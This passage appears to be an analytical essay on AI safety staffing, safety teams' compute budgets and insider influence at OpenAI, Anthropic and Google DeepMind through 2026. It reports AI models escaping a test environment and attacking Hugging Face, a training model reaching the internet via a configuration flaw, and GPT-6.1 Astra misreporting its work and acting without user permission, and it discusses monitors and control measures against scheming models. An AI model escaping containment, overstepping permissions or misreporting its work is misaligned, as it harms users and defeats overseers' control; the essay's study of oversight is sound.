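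The spring 2026 review lists similar gaps. Research managers, who keep projects on course and develop the people working on them, are particularly scarce, although they don't need to be outstanding researchers. An organisation may be unable to grow without an experienced head of operations. Employers also want people who understand both the technology and how governments make policy, and some government posts require a particular citizenship or a security clearance. There are too few grantmakers as well. Most fellowships train researchers, so they do little to fill these roles. The review's agreement with the MATS interviews is weaker confirmation than it seems, because its author had been in the field for four months and drew heavily on MATS material.

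MATS's admissions are some evidence against the idea that mentors are the bottleneck. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 scholars, when MATS expected to have about 80 places. Many senior people were evidently willing to supervise someone for a few months on a programme that pays the scholar and supplies a research manager to help. This is a much smaller commitment than hiring an employee, but it suggests that money and good managers can help a limited number of senior researchers supervise more people.

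AI safety is short of senior people, but experienced professionals from other fields can struggle to get hired. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 such professionals and seven people who lead or recruit for safety organisations. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready to advance, yet posts in the field stayed open for months. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Several employers asked about events attended and programmes completed, which favours people already in the community.

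Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the same problem, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented. Employers also had reasons for caution. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operational careers did surprisingly badly in work trials. Still, employers choose some of the shortage. An employer who has 20 plausible candidates and hires none has decided that a bad appointment would do more harm than an empty post. That may be right for an organisation of six people that handles sensitive research, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that the field has only a few years to solve its problems.

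### What the logarithmic model implies

The argument from neglectedness depends on diminishing returns. A simple way to write it down is to let the total value V of the field's work grow with the logarithm of its headcount N:

V = k ln N

The constant k stands for how much good the work can do. In this model, every doubling of the field adds the same value, so growing from 600 people to 1,200 is worth as much as growing from 6,000 to 12,000. One more person in a field of N people adds about k/N, so a newcomer to a field of 600 adds about ten times as much as a newcomer to a field of 6,000.

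Nobody has shown that AI safety follows this curve. If value grew with the square root of headcount instead, the newcomer to the smaller field would add only about 3.2 times as much. In a very young field, returns may even rise for a while, because the first people develop methods and train those who come later. The headcount is also uncertain. Both 1,000 and 3,000 are defensible totals for AI safety, and under the logarithmic model a person adds three times as much to a field of 1,000 as to one of 3,000. Because k differs between fields, a low N alone doesn't show that a field is a good one to join. The field may be small because there is little useful work that anyone knows how to do.

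The model's biggest simplification is that it treats people as interchangeable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a field has 150 senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, and that an unsupervised junior produces nothing. All 450 supervised places are full, and more juniors are waiting.

- One more junior adds nothing. If this junior takes a place that someone else would have had, the gain is only the difference between the two.
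- One more senior adds his or her own work and that of three juniors from the queue. The working field grows by four, which is worth 4k/600, or k/150.

The value of another senior researcher depends on the number of seniors already in the field (150), not on the field's total size (600). If each senior can supervise m juniors, and more juniors are waiting for supervision, a field with S seniors has (1 + m)S working researchers. Its value is k ln[(1 + m)S], so one more senior adds k/S. This result still holds when we count the time seniors spend supervising. If supervising each junior takes a tenth of a senior's working week, the field does the work of 555 people instead of 600, and each new senior adds 3.7 people's work instead of 4. The added value is then 3.7k/555, which is still k/150.

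With only 300 juniors and no queue, the simple model would apply again, and an extra junior or senior would add k/450. The real field is somewhere in between. Some juniors do good work without much help, and MATS had more offers of mentoring than it could use. Juniors also become seniors, and someone who adds almost nothing this year may supervise three others four years from now, so turning juniors away now leaves the field with fewer mentors later. How much that matters depends on how long the field has.

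So k/N probably overstates what a typical graduate adds and understates what a capable research manager adds. It also leaves out influential insiders. An executive who gets a company to adopt its researchers' findings makes the work of everyone already there more useful, which in the model increases k rather than N.

### AI systems as researchers

Headcount is a good measure of capacity only while people do most of the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. That is ten times the largest defensible estimate of the number of people in AI safety, though an agent isn't equivalent to a researcher and most of the agents weren't working on safety.

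Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic grouped about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each one was. It found no work that Claude did with full autonomy.

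According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that such estimates have no standard method and that an AI system is judging AI work. More importantly, the 26% figure doesn't measure speed. If AI did a quarter of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go only about a third faster. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. In its August risk report, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic judged its research to be significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast.

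Outsiders can check little of this. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence in the autumn. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The accompanying report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors.

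An internal Anthropic experiment tested Claude on a narrower skill, deciding what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The managers MATS interviewed had expected research taste, the sense of which experiments and directions are worth pursuing, to become more valuable as AI took over routine work. On this evidence, AI is improving at part of research taste too.

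Neither the 26% nor this experiment measures how much safety research AI can do. The 26% covers all of Anthropic's research and development, most of which aims at better models. The experiment tested single decisions within research already under way, not whether Claude can decide which safety problems matter or whether people can rely on its conclusions about a system that may be deceiving them.

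AI's effect on the value of one more person depends on whether it replaces researchers or makes them more productive. Suppose 600 people work alongside AI that can do the work of another 5,400. If the AI does the same jobs as the people, the field in effect has 6,000 researchers, and a newcomer adds only k/6,000. If it instead makes each person ten times as productive, total value is k ln(10N), and one more person still adds k/N, or k/600.

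AI seems to be making senior people more useful while threatening to remove the jobs in which people learn to become senior. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 coding sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. The managers in the MATS interviews reported that experienced engineers notice when AI has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. The managers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years.

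Automating safety research is also difficult because the AI doing the work may have the faults it is meant to find. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, hopes to build a model that is as good at alignment research as his colleagues and that they trust more than themselves. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains why this is hard. Models tend to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they are. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research points out that training discourages a model from admitting flaws in its work, since doing so would lower its score. A model that helps to train its successor could also pass on its blind spots. People who can recognise a bad result that looks good would then be scarce, and any headcount of the field overstates how many there are.

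The other scarce resource is computing. Mint reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used by AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research needs little computing. But if its AI labour is divided in roughly the same way as the computing for AI-driven research, other research gets about seven times as much of that labour as safety does. A company can change that ratio in a week, whereas training another senior researcher takes years.

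## What a few safety staff can do inside a company

What safety staff can achieve depends on how seriously their employer takes the danger. In *Ten people on the inside*, published in January 2025, Shlegeris planned for an employer that barely takes it seriously. He works at Redwood Research on cheap ways to limit the damage a hostile AI model could do. He developed many of the essay's ideas in conversation with his colleague Greenblatt.

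### Ten employees at a careless company

Shlegeris describes four levels of caution about misaligned AI. The most cautious company makes a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that its systems are safe enough to run. He takes this to mean that the systems have less than a 1% chance of escaping in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% if they try fairly hard to get around the safety measures. He doubts that companies under competitive pressure will meet this standard.

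The other three levels are riskier. A "rushed reasonable developer" wants to be careful but is in too much of a hurry to do it well. A "rushed unreasonable developer" is bad at putting safety measures in place and doesn't want to spend much effort on them. In an "existential war", the developer faces an enemy whose victory it considers as bad as an AI takeover, so it has reason to accept much more risk from its own systems.

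The ten employees work for a rushed unreasonable developer. Their company pays lip service to AI risk in general but has little interest in misalignment, and perhaps least of all in models that scheme against it. Shlegeris thinks this could easily happen, because a single careless company might lead the field, or several companies might be about equally advanced, in which case some would almost certainly be careless. He worries that safety researchers too often plan for a responsible developer with a large lead, which may not exist if powerful AI arrives soon.

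The ten would have the same tasks as the safety staff of a responsible company:

1. Gather concrete evidence of the risk, so that more people want to reduce it.
2. Put safety measures in place that make it less likely that an AI system escapes or causes some other disaster.
3. Do alignment research, with the aim of producing a model that people can trust as far as possible to take over such work.

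The ten safety staff would have far fewer resources. Shlegeris imagines a company where, as at many start-ups, people who want something done are fairly free to do it. The ten have little political standing, and they keep their jobs because leaving them alone is less trouble than firing them. Any measure they introduce must therefore use few resources, especially computing power, and put almost no burden on their colleagues, who would otherwise get it removed. A measure can be as complicated as the ten like if only they have to deal with it, but anything that touches another team's work has to be very simple.

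Shlegeris concludes that ten such people are much better than none, and that every major developer should have some. If several careless companies are equally advanced, he thinks their insiders should focus on stopping their own employer from causing a catastrophe, while staff at more careful companies can do the research that benefits everyone. He also wants researchers to develop safety techniques now that need few resources, including ones that outsiders can hand over to the ten. Redwood develops such techniques, so the scenario suits his own programme, though he presents it as one reason he chose it.

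He argues for having a few safety staff at companies that would otherwise have almost none. He usually advises worried staff to stay at a company with very few safety researchers, depending on their skills. He doesn't extend this advice to Anthropic, where he expects many people to try to put reasonable measures in place anyway, so one more would add much less. By his reasoning, a person would add the most at the company with the fewest safety staff, though the job is probably also least pleasant there.

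### How much computing the ten would get

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. The obvious starting point is an equal share for each researcher, which would give them 1% at a company with about 1,000 researchers.

One commenter, evidently Greenblatt, explained that he had argued for the higher figure because much of what the ten want to do would look sensible to people who don't share their worries. For instance, they could monitor how staff use AI or train a model to make forecasts and give advice. He thought such projects would get them somewhat more computing power than expected for a group of their size.

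The essay's main critic started from the same 1% and lowered it to about 0.3%. He is almost certainly Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind, since another commenter calls him Rohin and he argues from experience at Google. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks.) Shah's reasons were that the ten would not be a capabilities team of the kind that needs a lot of computing, and that their work must be less useful to the company than what its other researchers do, because otherwise those researchers would already be doing it.

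Shah didn't think much depended on the tenfold difference, because he believes that people can do useful safety work with 0.3%. He cared more about who the ten people were. He could imagine a carefully selected group getting 1%, but he saw no reason to assume careful selection, and he expected ten randomly chosen safety researchers to accomplish little. A defender of the essay conceded that at least some of the ten would need drive and political skill that are unusual among safety researchers. This means that the number of safety staff at a company is a poor guide to what they can do there, and that the shortage of capable senior people limits this plan too.

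### Whether any safety measure burdens nobody

Shah's biggest objection was that almost every useful measure affects other people's work. The systems at a large AI company are complicated and have to meet many requirements, and even asking another team for information takes up its time. A commenter who agreed with him said that such systems normally only just work. Their builders have moved on to something else, so anyone who wants to change the systems has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking them.

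The reply was that Shah was generalising from Google, which has more complicated production systems than most companies, and that the ten would deal mostly with AI the company uses internally. Shah made an exception for checking afterwards what internal AI systems had done, which would inconvenience some people only slightly and could also produce analyses the company wanted anyway. Another commenter suggested measures that improve the product itself, such as catching jailbreaks.

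Shah explained the difficulty more fully to Wiblin in December 2025. Google's Gemini is a single model that has to satisfy perhaps 100 requirements, such as following instructions, running fast and speaking many languages. A change that makes it safer can unexpectedly interfere with any of the other requirements. Google DeepMind can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, even though Shah thinks it cares about safety. Staff can adjust filters outside the model more easily, but filters don't solve every problem. His team has plenty of ideas, but needs people who will see obvious improvements through.

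Shah runs the team he was describing, so he has some incentive to attribute slow progress to complexity rather than to his employer's priorities. But if he is right, the ten at a careless company would face the same obstacles without their employer's goodwill. He also thinks company safety teams are probably the biggest influence on the technical safety of AI systems. He and Shlegeris mainly disagree about how much support insiders need to achieve anything.

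Figures from Anthropic suggest that a company can keep the burden of at least one kind of safety measure small. Business Today reports that an automatic monitor checks every action by AI agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before the action takes effect. In August 2026, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to human reviewers. Blocks this rare should seldom interrupt anyone's work, though the figures don't include the cost of building and running the monitor. Anthropic also wanted the monitor, whereas Shlegeris's ten would have to introduce measures that their company merely tolerated.

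### Isolation, hiring and secret projects

The ten might also fail at measures that are unobtrusive and need few resources. One commenter worried that a company would restrict what teams share with each other, so the ten could not inspect risky work themselves and would have to persuade someone on each team to do it for them. Shah replied that this can happen without anyone intending it, because information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people unless someone works hard to prevent that. He was willing to bet that most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would agree.

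A company might also decide that people who worry about misalignment always cause trouble, and stop hiring them. A group of ten would then shrink as people left, so managers who wanted fewer worried staff would only need to wait. Shlegeris has talked to many people who left leading AI companies they considered too careless, and he says most left because they found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere.

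The commenter's last concern was that the important decisions might move to a small inner group. If AI systems can do most of the research, a company's leaders could build superintelligence in secret with a few trusted people, perhaps because they fear leaks or want to seize power. The ten would keep their jobs but no longer have anything dangerous to monitor. This is the hardest failure to guard against, since neither easy-to-adopt techniques nor tact would help. It also becomes easier to arrange as AI takes over more of the work.

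A careless company may forbid the ten to publish the evidence they gather, or stop the research altogether, because the results could hurt its business. The commenter who raised this problem also noted that the company might dismiss evidence from outside, and didn't know which concern mattered more.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team should have had a much easier time than Shlegeris's ten people. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it warned that superintelligence might try to kill or enslave people and that nobody knew how to control it. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and co-founder, led the team with Leike. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over the next four years.

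*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the Superalignment team never received anything close to 20%, according to about half a dozen people who knew its work. The team got its computing through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between revisions, but management routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it lacked the computing for its more ambitious ideas.

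The promise was vague enough to be worth much less than it sounded. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest at the end. It was also a share of the computing secured by July 2023, which would shrink in relation to the company as the company grew. Let that amount be C a year, and suppose that OpenAI's computing grew g-fold each year. On the most generous reading, the team would get 0.2C every year, and its share of all the computing over four years would be

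0.8 ÷ (1 + g + g² + g³).

If computing tripled every year, this comes to 0.8 ÷ 40, or 2%, on the generous reading, and 0.5% if the promise meant 5% a year. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay guessed that 3% of a company's computing was probably more than OpenAI had promised Superalignment. That is correct even on the generous reading if OpenAI's computing grew more than about 2.6-fold a year.

An 18-month New Yorker investigation found that the team got 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That is far below either a 20% or a 5% annual share for the team's first year. It would fit the third reading, with most of the computing to come in the fourth year, but the team lasted only ten months. OpenAI has since said that the pledge covered safety work across the company and that it is keeping the pledge, although the 2023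 announcement tied the computing to the new team.

This is the closest thing to a test of the estimates for the ten, and it supports Shah's. Superalignment had about 25 people at the end, and OpenAI had fewer than 1,000 employees in late 2023, so the team made up more than 2.5% of the staff and a larger share of the researchers. It therefore had less computing power than its size would suggest, despite a public promise and a co-founder in charge. Ten people without such a promise or a co-founder to lead them could hardly count on 3% of a company's computing power.

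Most of Kahn's sources traced the worst shortages to the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever sat on the board, voted for the dismissal and delivered the news. After Altman returned, Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its computing power. This account implies that the team's computing budget depended on one man's relations with the chief executive. One source said instead that the shortages had existed from the start. If so, even a co-founder on the board couldn't get the team what OpenAI had promised. Kahn's sources were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but five of them supported Leike's public complaint that his team had struggled for computing power, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

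Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its members to other parts of the company. More departures followed over the summer, and by August Fortune (2024) had named eight other safety researchers who had left, including another co-founder, John Schulman.

Superalignment is a closer test of Shlegeris's budget than of his plan, because the team wanted large amounts of computing for ambitious research, while the ten people in his plan would choose measures that need little. The published experiments suggest that safety staff can still achieve something on a small budget.

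Dissolving a separate team may also do some good. OpenAI said that it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to this, though he granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Shah's account of Gemini supports integration, because people who build a model are better placed to change it than people who send them requests. But researchers who report to someone with a product to finish have nobody senior whose only job is to represent them.

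### Safety teams in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in under two years (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over, at first on an interim basis.

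Weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides agree on most of the facts. Senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk separately. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Jain and the team still exists, while the objection in Constantin's original article was that no single team now considers all the risks together. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The effect on safety depends on how much authority Jain has, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

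During the same summer, OpenAI imposed disruptive safety measures after its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It moved risky research into more isolated computer environments, starting with safety and alignment work, and left many other projects waiting. If its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, and the safety, security and research teams cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI acknowledged that the measures were very costly and delayed its research.

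The monitoring alone uses computing equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. This is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023, because it isn't used for research and is measured against only the monitored models. But it takes far more resources than anything the ten people in Shlegeris's scenario could have proposed, and colleagues had to put up with the disruption. Those ten are limited by what managers will tolerate, and a serious incident can change that within weeks. Safety staff who have a measure ready when one happens may get much more than they could have asked for a month earlier.

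In September, safety testing also led OpenAI to abandon its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Jain said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. This was a fairly easy test of the safety staff's influence, because a model that misleads its users is a worse product and OpenAI had released the predecessor less than a month before. It would be harder for safety staff to stop the release of a dangerous model that customers loved.

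OpenAI has since made such checks more formal. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so OpenAI is, by its own account, short of the most cautious level on Shlegeris's scale. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews give reviewers fixed points at which to object, which the ten would lack.

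A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security throughout the company. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and has tested frontier models for the US government, is joining it. He won't run a team, but he will have more formal authority than anyone on the Superalignment team had after Sutskever left the board.

Anthropic's safety work also used a modest share of research computing, 6% in one week of July 2026. The accompanying figure of 12% is disputed. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, it is the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven research, not the portion of AI-driven research computing that went to safety.

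The 3% that Shlegeris imagined is a share of all the company's computing, including what it uses to serve customers, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of its research and development computing. If research and development took half of Anthropic's computing, the 6% would be 3% of the total. Anthropic has many times more than ten people working on safety and was founded with safety as its focus. This is another reason to think that ten safety employees tolerated at another company would get well under 3%, even if Anthropic's estimate is too low, as it says it may be.

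Anthropic's safety staff also have to compete for resources. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the company acknowledges in its draft prospectus for investors that safety research and model development draw on the same limited computing, money and skilled researchers. It also says that it needs a continuous series of new models to stay competitive and that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. The draft doesn't disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety.

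## Persuading a company from within

Shlegeris's ten employees would get their safety measures in place mostly by not inconveniencing anyone. That approach can't delay a release, pause a training run or multiply a safety budget, because those require changing what the company's leaders decide. Proponents of influential insiders argue that someone who wants AI to progress will be better at changing those decisions than someone who wants the work to stop.

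### Why managers might listen to an enthusiast

An objection is more informative when it comes from someone who seldom objects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one planned release in ten is dangerous. A critic of AI development objects to all the dangerous releases and to 95% of the safe ones. An enthusiast objects to only 60% of the dangerous releases, but to just 5% of the safe ones. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a release is dangerous once a manager has heard an objection:

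odds after = odds before × P(objection if dangerous) ÷ P(objection if safe)

Before either objection, the odds of danger are 1 to 9. The critic's objection multiplies them by 1 ÷ 0.95, which raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 10.5%. The enthusiast's objection multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.05, or 12, which raises the probability from 10% to 57%. A manager who dismisses the critic's objection but stops when the enthusiast objects may therefore be reasoning well.

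But the enthusiast overlooks four in ten dangerous releases. A manager who hears no objection will lower the estimated danger to about 4.5%, so the releases the enthusiast misses look safer than if nobody had checked them. The extra weight also comes from being selective, so a critic who objected only to the worst releases would deserve the same hearing, even without wanting AI to progress.

In 2022 Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that the whole safety community should stay on good terms with the companies. He said the companies funded capable safety teams and let them use the latest models because people there liked AI safety, and that a hostile campaign might end that. It might also turn AI researchers against safety work, since most of them like AI research and could come to see its critics the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Shaming the companies would also do the most damage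 to those whose leaders cared most about safety, which were the ones he wanted to stay ahead.

Alexander hoped that friendly companies would help with stopgaps, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Something similar may now be coming, as thezvi reported in September 2026 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to found a joint safety standards body by early 2027. But the companies had just been through a summer of security incidents and politicians were demanding action, so good relations with the safety community can explain only part of the plan.

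Employees also know what can be done. According to the Brookings commentary, the people closest to the technology can tell which fixes will help and which will backfire. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, is an example. In a statement in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but it overstepped its authority too often. An outsider can demand a more obedient model but would struggle to say how much persistence to give up for it.

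Daily contact with colleagues gives an employee many small chances to raise a problem before the company makes a decision that is awkward to reverse. According to a Brookings piece, even fairly new hires can affect how a company tests a model. 80,000 Hours suggests that an employee can become part of a company's "conscience", especially if the company is small. Few frontier companies are still small, so a new recruit will get to know a much smaller share of colleagues than an early employee did.

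### Bargaining power

An employer may give way to scarce staff just to keep them, even if they haven't convinced anyone that they are right. The Brookings commentary lists actions by AI staff that are rare elsewhere in Silicon Valley: opposing military contracts, asking the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own company, and revolting to get executives to set up new oversight bodies.

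A company that looks only at cost will give way when

C < n × p × L

where C is the cost of the concession, n is the number of people asking for it, p is the extra chance that each of them leaves if the company refuses, and L is the cost of losing one of them. Suppose that losing a top researcher costs $20 million and that a refusal makes one researcher 10% likelier to leave. The company should then concede anything that costs less than $2 million. That might pay for a better test, but hardly for a month's delay to a flagship model. If 50 such researchers ask together, and a refusal makes each of them 50% likelier to leave, the limit rises to $500 million.

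Scarcity gives staff power mainly when they act together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to bring Altman back. A Brookings piece says they have barely begun to use this power, and suggests they could elect a representative to the board or form a works council, a body through which employees advise executives.

Managers may learn the most from an enthusiast's objections but find an enthusiast's threat to resign the least believable, because someone who loves building AI probably won't leave over a safety measure. A worried safety researcher might well resign, but losing them may do little harm to the company's products.

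Automation could reduce the power of AI staff, which the commentary expected to grow along with the technology. L falls once AI systems can do most of what a departing researcher did, and Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, noted that OpenAI had predicted it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months. His own forecast ranges from several months to several years. The few people who direct the AI systems may become even harder to replace, but most staff would lose their bargaining power just as the company's decisions became most dangerous.

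### From a concern to a decision

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI finds that a new model is alarmingly good at breaking into computer systems. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, the test results go into a report for an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides what to do and accepts any remaining risk, though the board can reverse the decision.

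The advisory group can't block anything, and leaders may decide without it. They also appoint its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms that the leaders can renew. The group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so the process suits a researcher who proposes a narrow fix better than one who wants the project to end. If another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but it must, among other conditions, announce the change and stay more careful than that company.

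The researcher's concern has to get through at least five steps. Colleagues must accept the finding, the group must take it up, the group must recommend a change, an executive must agree, and engineers must make the change work. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, about a third of such concerns lead to a change. At 60%, only 8% do. The steps aren't really independent, because a researcher whom everyone trusts has better odds at all of them, so trust matters more than it would if only one person had to agree.

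OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases would give safety staff a firmer role in training runs. In thezvi's summary, staff should record dissenting views, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve a run. If all three have to agree, the head of safety can stop a run, a power the advisory group lacks over releases. thezvi would also like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all.

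In September Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. That puts him above the chief executive in this process, although OpenAI doesn't employ him. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) adds that he is a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, the business. The committee can demand reports from the company's leaders and review their decisions.

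Christiano's appointment is hard to square with the theory that companies listen to enthusiasts. On joining the board, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He joined because he believed that OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. In lectures two months later, he said that building AI as fast as possible would lead to about a 50% chance of an AI takeover, and that development may need to slow down or stop. But he also helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind ChatGPT, so few people have more technical standing. His appointment suggests that such standing can count for more than enthusiasm, at least with a nonprofit board whose job is oversight. He has asked people to judge AI companies by behaviour that outsiders can verify. It is fair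 to judge his own influence the same way, and no public decision yet shows it.

At Anthropic, the people to persuade are the founders. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the company's plans for going public leave ordinary shareholders with almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. If staff convince the founders that a costly delay is necessary, shareholders can't outvote them. Staff who fail to convince the founders can only hope that the trust will use its power over the board.

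### The spread of safety frameworks

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy", which requires stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's policy influenced both. If so, a few people at one company affected safety practices at its two main rivals.

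Pressure from governments is the other likely cause. In October 2023, just before the British government's summit on AI safety, OpenAI (2023) presented its planned framework as progress on voluntary commitments it had made in July. The two explanations are compatible. Political pressure gave each company a reason to publish something, and Anthropic's policy was a ready example of what to publish. In that case, Anthropic's staff probably had more influence on the content of the other frameworks than on whether companies published them. Companies now also have legal reasons to keep their frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is meant to comply with a California law and the European Union's code of practice.

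A framework reduces risk only if it changes what a company does, and there is some evidence that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has. It requires extra safeguards for a model whose abilities reach the "Critical" level, even while the model is still in development. In August 2026 OpenAI's tests suggested that its unreleased model Astra might reach that level in hacking. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI said on 7 August that it was pausing internal work on Astra until it could meet stricter security controls. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reported that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack doesn't fully explain why OpenAI held the model back.

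An employee who helps to write such a rule can affect a decision years later without having to win the argument again. This may be the most durable influence an insider can have, but leaders can still rewrite the rules. The 2025 revision dropped the risk of AI systems manipulating people's opinions from the framework, and in August 2026 OpenAI was planning to change the framework again. OpenAI also paused work on Astra only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which may have made managers apply the rule more strictly than they would have in the spring.

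### The pauses in training

Incidents, more than argument, led to OpenAI's two wider pauses. The two-week pause in August followed the attack on Hugging Face. The other began in late September, after a model in training exploited a configuration mistake to reach the internet and contact an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, says that pause ended on 1 October.

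Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a monitoring system flagged the September breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. No employee had to persuade a sceptical manager that something had gone wrong, but staff had built that system and made the case for it. When they tested it on the record of the Hugging Face attack, it raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the models escaped from their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. If insiders changed any minds, they probably did so earlier in the summer, when OpenAI was deciding how much to spend on monitoring.

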